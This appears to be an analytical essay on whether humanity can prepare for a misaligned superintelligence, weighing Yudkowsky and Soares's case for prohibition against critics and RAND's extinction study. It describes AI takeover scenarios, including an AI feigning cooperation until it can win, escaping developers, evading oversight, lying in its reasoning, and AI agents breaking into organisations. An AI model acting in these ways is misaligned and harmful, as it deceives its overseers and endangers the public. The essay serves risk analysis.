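# Can humanity prepare for superintelligence, or only decline to build it?

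## What superintelligence is and what preparing for it could mean

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and programming to planning and persuasion. Many writers call it ASI, for artificial superintelligence. Experts generally do not consider any existing system superintelligent, but several companies openly aim to build one. Some researchers expect that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, and they disagree about what people could usefully do beforehand. One camp holds that no shelter, stockpile, defence or emergency plan would help, so only refusing to build such a system would lower the risk. This camp includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The camp's opponents variously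 argue that even a superintelligence would face physical limits, that societies can become harder to attack, or that a ban would fail or require giving up too much.

### Superintelligence and existing AI

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses the term for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than that group and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with unlimited tools could first build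 a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem.

This stricter definition matters for defence because a defence ministry or a public health agency is itself a large group of coordinated experts. A system that met DeepMind's definition would be better than these opponents at the thinking part of their jobs. Genewein and colleagues stress that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the difficulty of some computations limit any machine. But they also list advantages that software has over people. An AI system can run faster on better hardware, move from one computer to another, and make perfect copies of itself with all its memories. The copies can then share what each learns. All of these advantages grow with computing power.

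Superhuman skill in one field is not enough to make a system superintelligent. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each far better than people at one task and useless at others. The general-purpose models of late 2026 are harder to classify. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and found the steps valid. In December, The Week's *What does AI's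 proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* described experts as still trying to understand it.

Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without being taught. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), which covered the exchange, adds that researchers have no agreed threshold for either AGI or superintelligence. LeCun is right that one extraordinary proof doesn't make a system better than people at nearly everything. But his examples mostly involve physical skill, and a system could be very dangerous without it.

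On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), the order for now gives the new term the old legal definition of AI. The phrase can therefore refer to an ordinary chatbot in American government documents from that date on.

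### Misalignment, loss of control and takeover

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and the rest of humanity did not intend and would not accept. Developers train a modern model on enormous amounts of text and then reward the behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals line by line, so its tendencies may differ from the ones they wanted. Even without malice, a system with a harmless-sounding goal might treat people as obstacles, or treat the things they need as raw material.

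Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. An example would be a model that had copied itself onto computers around the world, where nobody could find every copy. The hacking incidents of 2026, in which autonomous AI agents broke into outside organisations, did not go that far.

In a takeover, which goes a step beyond loss of control, an AI system, or several together, gains lasting power over the world against human wishes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of ways this could happen. At one end, a single system behaves cooperatively until it is strong enough to win, then attacks without warning. At the other, people and institutions gradually cede control as AI replaces humans in the economy, politics and social life. The gradual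 version is difficult for emergency planners because it may have no visible beginning.

Whether any of this is worth preparing for depends on what one expects advanced AI to do, and Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three schools. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" predict that humanity will lose control of ASI and then die out or be permanently subjugated. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect progress just as fast but assume that the operators will keep control, so that the first country or company to build ASI could overpower all the others. A third and looser group, supporters of the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to do much of the work people do now without overturning civilisation. The claim that all preparation fails belongs to the extinction doctrine, whereas supporters of the dominance doctrine fear the people who would control ASI. The physicist Chanda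 Prescod-Weinstein goes further. In remarks reported by the news site Common Dreams, she denied that superintelligence is coming at all and said the danger lies in the people who control AI.

### Takeoff speed and the state of AI in late 2026

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, which could take days, months or years. If it took years, governments would probably see smaller accidents first and could build defences in response. If it took days, they would have to rely on defences already in place.

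The case for a fast takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Even without this loop, the inputs to AI grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends, cheaper hardware (about 1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), to get roughly a tenfold increase in effective computing power each year. With the loop, the growth rate could rise as the systems improve, though they do not treat that as certain. Real-world growth runs into shortages and diminishing returns, and it tends to flatten into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research, and a slowdown that came only after AI had far surpassed human ability would not be reassuring.

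There is now some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants. The finding deserves some caution because it covers one company and relies on Anthropic's own version of a capability index. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the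 evidence METR had found most informative.

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the models' remaining shortcomings were no longer a matter of intelligence but of specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could control fully unconstrained self-improvement. Wang sells the technology he is describing, but some forecasters outside the companies also think it is near. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect 2027 to bring an automated AI researcher that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35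 to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The METR report was their largest single reason, so its weaknesses also affect their forecasts. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is a little less confident, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of the automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Sceptics think such forecasts rely too heavily on tidy test problems. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, with the gap widening between June and October. His figures include little or nothing from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both findings may be correct.

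One can accept that AI is heading towards superintelligence and still be unsure how soon it will arrive or how quickly it would change the world afterwards, a distinction Dan Williams (2026) draws in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The case for preparing does not need a firm date, because a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence within a few years would be reason enough to ask which measures could work. But the date does determine which of those measures people could finish in time.

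### Four kinds of preparation

Preparation here means anything people do beforehand to limit the harm if a misaligned superintelligence comes into existence. It falls into four kinds, depending on who acts and when the measure takes effect.

| Kind | Who acts | When it takes effect | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Individuals, families, small communities | After a catastrophe has begun | Stockpiles of food, water and medicine; refuges, which are places with the supplies and construction to let people outlive a catastrophe outside |
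| Societal | Governments, businesses, public services | During an attack and in the recovery | Resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks |
| Technical | AI developers; owners of likely targets | While the system is running, ideally before it does harm | Confinement, which limits what a system can reach from the place where it runs; hardening, which secures the things it might attack |
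| Emergency response | Governments, AI developers, data-centre operators | Once control has slipped | Detecting the problem, shutting systems down, cutting connections, coordinating between countries |

Each kind of preparation depends on an assumption about the disaster. A refuge is useful only if the danger eventually passes or the superintelligence doesn't look for the people inside. Resilience depends on an attack resembling shocks a society can recover from, such as a long blackout or an epidemic. Developers can confine a system properly only if they suspect it is dangerous before they have proof. For an emergency plan to work, someone must notice the problem while the system can still be switched off.

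Much of this work has uses that have nothing to do with superintelligence. A city with spare electrical transformers copes better with storms, and hardening against an AI attacker also keeps out human ones. In December 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that the US government and companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. People can support this kind of hardening without believing in an AI takeover. But Leo McKee-Reid, who runs the AI safety start-up Neolithic, told Common Dreams that "we're extremely unprepared" for AI-enabled cyberattacks, bioterrorism or the loss of control to a rogue AI. He gave this as a reason to pause AI research rather than as a plan for catching up.

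### Prevention and alignment

Prevention means stopping a dangerous system from coming into existence. A company can do it alone by declining to train a model, and companies or governments can do it together by agreeing to pause. Its strongest form is prohibition, a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanent or until stated conditions are met. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill for such a ban in September 2026. Prevention has to work against the companies and states that want to build a superintelligence. These human opponents are more familiar than the superintelligence that preparation has to work against. This difference gives the case for prohibition much of its appeal, but it also means that one determined builder could undo the ban by escaping it.

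Another route is alignment research, which tries to make an AI system safe by design, so that it pursues goals people would accept even when it is powerful enough to ignore what they want. If it succeeded, people could build a superintelligence that they would not need to hide from or fight. Most of the leading AI companies are counting on some version of alignment, and the dominance doctrine assumes that the builders will be able to control what they build. The extinction doctrine holds that the techniques will not be ready in time. Lifland and colleagues are similarly pessimistic and say companies are not on track to align even the automated researcher they expect in 2027.

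Even if alignment worked, Mowshowitz argues, strong forces would push people to hand over decisions to the superintelligence, and nobody has a good plan for what to do instead. Wang also urged against a "handover" of society to AI but did not say how to avoid one.

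## The argument that preparation fails and only not building works

The best-known version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky was already this pessimistic in 2022, when he announced on April Fool's Day that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because survival was unattainable (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The book does offer a way to survive, which is to halt all work that could lead to superintelligence.

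The argument in the book and its online supplement comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers using present methods would produce a misaligned superintelligence.
2. It could overcome any human defence.
3. Its goals would leave no room for human survival.
4. Humanity would get no second attempt.

Therefore nothing that people prepare beforehand would change the outcome, and only not building the system would.

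### The reasons behind the premises

Yudkowsky and Soares expect misalignment because of how AI systems are trained. They call these systems "grown, not crafted" because nobody can read a model's goals off the billions of numbers that training produces. They also think that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks gives it something that works like desire, much as the chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps as if it wanted to win. These desires may differ from what the developers intended. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to healthy food but leads people with modern technology to Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to fail in a similar way once systems have many more options.

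Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, partly because software has advantages in speed and copying. They add that a superintelligence might use science that humans haven't discovered, and they compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, also speaking on Clearer Thinking, compared the gap in intelligence to that between an average human and a mouse or an ant. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make a somewhat milder claim than certain defeat, describing attempts to counter, contain or keep up with such systems as "a dicey affair".

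Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to hate people. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, they argue that it would have to care about people in exactly the right way, a "small, narrow target" that developers in a hurry would probably miss. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% good. One that shared every human value except the love of novelty might make everyone repeat the same "best" day forever. One that wanted to preserve humanity might first edit people to suit its other preferences, much as conservationists might edit parasites out of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations and think the reality would be worse. But people are still alive in several of them, so the page supports the claim that humanity would have no good future better than the claim that nobody would survive.

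The last premise is that developers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. The methods must still work once the AI is strong enough that it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. In a passage of the supplement that a reader copied into the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine trying to learn whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator of the country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town would not reveal much, since the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job.

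Yudkowsky (2026) takes another example from space flight in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Controllers lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Investigators think a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could go out and repair the probe, but its engineers were alive to learn from the mistake. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a failed superintelligence project might leave no scientists to carry on.

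*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, collects comments from several former American officials who have praised the book. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the White House on national security, found it a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Fiona Hill, formerly of the National Security Council, called it an urgent plea to step back from self-annihilation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but still thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a film about the book. The film's presenter found the argument compelling and ended up more worried than when he started, but in the organisation's *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* he still sees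 "a real case that we can handle this", as humanity has so far handled decades of nuclear weapons on high alert.

### Extinction risk as a product of three chances

A simple formula makes it easier to see what the conclusion requires. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, write the probability *p* that a particular danger wipes out humanity as

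*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Prevention lowers *c*, response lowers *g*, and resilience lowers *e*. For superintelligence, *c* is roughly the chance that someone builds a misaligned one. An emergency shutdown would lower *g*, and a refuge would lower *e*.

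Suppose that *c* is 0.4 and that, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the other two are 1. The table compares three measures, using numbers chosen only for illustration.

| Measure | *c* | *g* | *e* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Prevention that halves the chance of a catastrophe | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A shelter that works in one case out of 100 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.396 |
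| An emergency response that works half the time | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

Prevention lowers the risk by 0.2, fifty times as much as the shelter, which lowers it by 0.004. But the emergency response in the last row also lowers it by 0.2, even though *g* started at 1, so a factor can be very high and still be worth working on. Preparation is useless only if *g* and *e* stay at 1 whatever anyone does beforehand.

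Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that high factors are often difficult to reduce, and that it may be much harder to bring a near-certainty down to 50% than to halve a smaller probability. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for example, the damage would almost certainly be global, so they would spend money on prevention (deflecting asteroids) and resilience (securing food) rather than on response (containing the damage). Yudkowsky and Soares in effect make the same claim about superintelligence, except that they rule out resilience as well as response.

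Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly support this. They classify an AI that deliberately kills people as an "agency risk" and note that a deliberate attacker may be able to anticipate people's survival plans and act against them. But they don't conclude that resilience is hopeless against such an attacker, and they mention permanently staffed underground refuges as one measure that might help.

A little doubt is also enough to give preparation some value. Suppose someone is 90% sure that no emergency response could work but thinks there is a 10% chance that a good one would stop half of all attacks. With such a response in place, the expected value of *g* is 0.95, and *p* falls from 0.4 to 0.38. This reduction is a tenth of the benefit of halving *c* and five times the benefit of the shelter.

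The formula covers only extinction. If a superintelligence took over the world and a few thousand people survived in refuges, the refuges would have lowered *e*, but humanity would still have lost control of its future. Someone who thinks a permanent takeover is nearly as bad as extinction should therefore value refuges less than the formula suggests.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that preparation fails could mean that it does nothing, that it does much less than prevention, or that it achieves less than prevention for the same effort. Someone can reject one of these claims and accept another.

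The claim that preparation does nothing means that no preparation can change *g* or *e*. This is the conclusion of the numbered argument, and a single defence with a modest chance of working would refute it. It also applies only to systems that are already powerful enough to win. A weaker misaligned AI might attack too early. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more powerful AIs to come later and sees this as its best opportunity. Good preparation could help defeat that attempt, and people would then have a warning and some time to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since their argument is about the stronger system that comes afterwards.

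The claim that preparation does much less than prevention is easier to defend. In the table, the shelter does some good and prevention does far more. People who believe this would put prevention first but have no reason to oppose shelters. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence would be milder if those who call preparation futile meant only this.

The third claim is about how much each unit of effort lowers the risk, and it can be false even when the second is true. If prevention lowers the risk by 0.2 and takes 100 units of effort, it lowers the risk by 0.002 per unit. A shelter that lowers the risk by 0.004 and takes one unit achieves twice as much per unit. These numbers are invented, and a real shelter might do nothing, but the option with the larger total benefit can still achieve less per unit of effort. The comparison also changes as spending grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues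 expect diminishing returns from each layer of defence, because people take the easiest and most effective steps first. With a large enough budget, they would usually fund prevention, response and resilience together, provided that each has a decent chance of stopping the danger. With a small budget, it may be best to put everything into one of them.

Some preparation is for a future in which people keep control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses challenges that include the rights of digital beings and the allocation of valuable resources in space, and warns that many of them won't go well "unless we prepare in advance". Yudkowsky and Soares could agree and still say that none of this preparation matters if the first superintelligence is misaligned.

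### Whether developers can solve alignment in time

The word "only" in the conclusion depends on the first premise, that present methods would produce a misaligned system. The factor *c* is the chance that someone builds a superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it would be misaligned if built. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, *c* is 0.4. A prohibition that halved the first chance would lower *c* to 0.2, and so would alignment research that halved the second. If developers can solve alignment in time, building safely is a third option besides preparing and not building.

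Yudkowsky and Soares think people could one day build an AI that reliably does what its makers mean, though they compare current proposals to alchemy. They write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and that the real choice is between rushing ahead and "taking the time to do the job properly". So they want people to stop now and perhaps build later, and they disagree with the AI companies largely about how much time the work needs. Some campaigners go further and say nobody has shown that alignment is possible.

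Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the work is so difficult by comparing it to three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for unusual weaknesses. With a superintelligence, that opponent could be the system the engineers are trying to make safe.

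Kraus is not convinced by arguments from analogy. He suggests one could equally point out that nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives, while superintelligence has so far grown out of fairly harmless chat assistants. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2025, when he made it, because AI agents have since broken into outside organisations. His objection to the comparison with evolution is stronger. No engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, examine the system, run new tests and change what they don't like. This makes a gap between intended and actual goals less likely than it was for humans, although developers can correct only the faults their tests reveal.

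Kraus thinks perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI systems could do much of the alignment research themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem on its own would already be too dangerous to trust. They also say that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds this overconfident, because near-future systems may be capable enough to have useful ideas and still safe enough to work with.

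The question of checking seems to me the more serious one for the optimists.

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, but no comparable program can verify that an AI will behave well in circumstances it has never met. AI systems would also have to do a great deal of alignment work while they are already useful and not yet dangerous, and that period could be short if development continues at full speed. Some people who expect AI to help with alignment therefore also want a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are not on track to align even an automated researcher, which also supports a slowdown.

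The other main hope is that developers will learn from smaller failures. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher argues that humanity will face a long sequence of models, each slightly more capable than the last and already in use, rather than a single decisive test. If these models were developing hidden goals, he would expect to see increasingly large failures well before one could kill everyone. He admits that people might explain these failures away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

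His critics reply that an AI that could not yet take over would have good reason to behave. Developers might improve their monitoring after every failure they caught, but that monitoring would face its decisive test only when an AI could take over. Another participant notes that present models still sometimes lie in their written reasoning or delete whole codebases. He would find the companies' plans more plausible if they could first bring such failures close to zero. Someone else warns that even this could mislead, because visible failures can become rarer while the underlying problem remains.

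The discussion under *Irretrievability* helps clear up a misunderstanding behind part of this dispute. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything from experiments before it. Yudkowsky's defenders say he holds only the first, and that the question is whether people would learn enough. The disagreement is then about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which neither side has measured. Having only one attempt also doesn't make failure likely, since, as one reader observes, both sides in a war may get a single chance and one of them often succeeds.

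The break-ins of 2026 fit both accounts. People could see and study these failures long before any AI was able to take over, as the alignment researcher would expect. The break-ins also happened at companies that were trying to prevent such behaviour, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of systems that developers grow without understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares have given good reasons to doubt that alignment will be ready if companies build superintelligence within a few years, but they have not shown that it can't be. Their claim that only not building works is therefore a judgement about time and skill that could change with the evidence.

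### Expert estimates of extinction risk

Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a figure that Kraus considers premature. If we read it as an estimate of *p*, each of the three factors must be at least 99.5%, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any one of them. Yudkowsky evidently thinks that *c*, the factor that a prohibition would lower, is almost 1 on the present course but that governments could still reduce it. His critics can likewise argue that *g* and *e* are almost 1 on the present course but could still be reduced.

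Most experts give much lower numbers. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Both predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so opinion may have changed. There is also no record of past cases to check such numbers against. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, finds that extinction from natural causes is very unlikely and that estimates for human-made dangers are far more uncertain.

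These estimates also don't show whether preparation works. One person might answer 5% because they see a 5% chance that anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence and are sure that it would kill everyone (0.05 × 1 × 1). Another might see a 50% chance that someone builds one, a 20% chance that it then causes a global catastrophe, and a 50% chance that nobody survives the catastrophe (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). The first person agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that preparation is useless, while the second sees a 90% chance that people would stop the system or that some would survive the catastrophe.

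## Whether a superintelligence could overcome every defence

The second premise is that a misaligned superintelligence would overcome any human defence. Nobody can test this directly, because no superintelligence exists, and present AI is a poor substitute. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted on their own in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear. The case for the premise therefore depends on what AI agents might do once they had these abilities.

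### The advantages of a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares believe a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person, because the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire. At a thousand times human speed, it would have the equivalent of 19 years to plan its next move while a government took a week to agree on a response.

A superintelligence could also run as a very large number of copies. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective computing power would grow by a factor of ten billion if the trends of the past decade continued for another decade. For every copy of a model that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people alive. The trends may not last, and larger models would use up some of the gain, but an attacker wouldn't need nearly that many copies.

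A better planner could use these advantages together, for example by behaving well for years while it prepared several routes to power. At first it would need people to do things for it in the physical world, so the premise relies heavily on persuasion. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, suggest in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that persuasion may fail and that each attempt risks exposing the plan. But a system that talks to millions of people needs to persuade only a few of them.

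The hardest advantage to assess is technology humans haven't thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters of their book to a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developers, starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. But Genewein and colleagues say it is by no means certain that a superintelligence could reshape matter at will with tiny robots or cure ageing.

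Some people who reject the rest of the argument, such as supporters of the dominance doctrine, accept much of this premise. Amadori and colleagues list the ways these supporters expect a country with ASI to defeat its rivals, including coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that prevent retaliation and an enormous expansion of factory output. But in that scenario the AI starts with the support of a state's army, budget and industry, whereas a misaligned system would have to acquire its own.

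### Why proponents do not name a method

An ordinary chess player can be almost certain of losing to Stockfish without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict the program's moves could play as well as it does. People who expect a superintelligence to win reason the same way, so they resist demands to say exactly how it would do so. Humans might be able to block any method they named, but that would still leave the methods nobody had thought of.

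In a related example from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), a chimpanzee at the top of a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Others object that even a very clever being can't do what is physically impossible. Both points can be true. Humans understand physics far better than chimpanzees do, and can be confident that no AI will send a signal faster than light. But the armies of 1825 could not have prepared for a helicopter, even though it breaks no law of physics known at the time.

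The claim is hard to refute because it names no method. If a critic shows that one attack would fail, a believer can always reply that a superintelligence would find another. Chess players have better evidence that a program would beat them, because they have watched programs beat people in thousands of games. There is no similar record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence.

The claim can be partly tested, though. If it is right, models should keep getting past defences that experts considered adequate, in ways the experts hadn't foreseen. Security researchers can look for this as models improve. The break-ins of 2026 are slight evidence for the claim. A long series of failed attacks on well-built defences would be evidence against it.

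AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes two kinds of task in which there is little room to do better than humans. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. For example, a superintelligence could not beat a careful adult at tic-tac-toe. Others are so hard that no intelligence could do them well. To refute the premise that a superintelligence could overcome every defence, a critic would need a defence that sets the attacker a task of one of these kinds.

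### RAND's study of human extinction

In 2025 a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician did look for specific ways an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard them as existential risks.

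*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that an AI could probably not eliminate humanity with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, they could not hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and might rebuild the population.

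The team did consider an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought even deadlier pathogens were probably possible and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would have most difficulty reaching communities that isolated themselves.

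Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that were still habitable, including the poles. But geoengineering with much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. A few hundred megatons of these gases would be enough, less than the amount of plastic people make in a year. The AI would have to get the gases produced without international monitors stopping it.

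Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without humans, since it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed

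An AI would need all four of these to succeed, so defenders would have to deny it only one. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the overall finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do considerable damage if people gave it enough access and authority.

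An AI could take over and still leave millions of people alive, so the study is more informative about *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, than about whether humanity could defend itself. The study also covers only three known dangers, so it can't rule out danger from a technology that nobody has invented.

Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, replied that an AI in control of the world could kill any survivors whenever it liked. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* cites historical genocides as evidence that killing a population is easy for whoever already rules it. The AI might have billions of years to carry out its plan. This is a good reply to anyone who expects isolated communities to stay safe, but it doesn't support the second premise, because it assumes the AI has already beaten humanity's defences.

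### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on earlier RAND work on limits that even a superintelligence could not overcome. They group these limits under computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world.

Computational complexity describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems the work grows so quickly that a computer a million times faster could handle only slightly larger cases. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses this to argue against unlimited machine intelligence, and adds that no amount of speed would solve an undecidable problem, one that no general method can solve. The paper concedes that much of AI uses rules of thumb to handle problems that would be intractable in the worst case, but argues that rules of thumb have limits too.

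This concession makes the argument less reassuring. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that such results are mainly about methods guaranteed to solve every case of a problem. An attacker has to solve only the case in front of it, and a good answer may be enough. Delivery companies can't check every route between a thousand addresses, yet they find decent routes every day. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionately large gain. For example, a general slightly better than his opponent may win every battle without finding the perfect plan. The paper also says that an AI can draw on extra resources.

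Information theory sets a firmer limit, because a system can't work out what its data don't contain. Suppose two people encrypt a message with a truly random key as long as the message, and use the key only once. Every possible message of that length then fits the encrypted text equally well, so an eavesdropper who has only that text can't tell which is right, however intelligent it is. Greater intelligence might still help the eavesdropper steal the key or deceive the recipient, so the encryption keeps the message secret only if people also guard against attacks like these.

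Weather-like systems show how quickly greater precision stops paying off. AI Impacts defines a chaotic system as one in which uncertainty grows exponentially, so that reliable prediction becomes impossible after a certain time. If the error doubles every *T* days, a forecast stays useful for

*t* = *T* × log₂(*L* / *d*)

days, where *d* is the error in the first measurement and *L* is the error at which the forecast becomes worthless. The table takes *T* as two days and *L* as 1, values chosen only for illustration.

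| Error in the first measurement | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| One part in a thousand | 20 days |
| One part in a million | 40 days |
| One part in a billion | 60 days |

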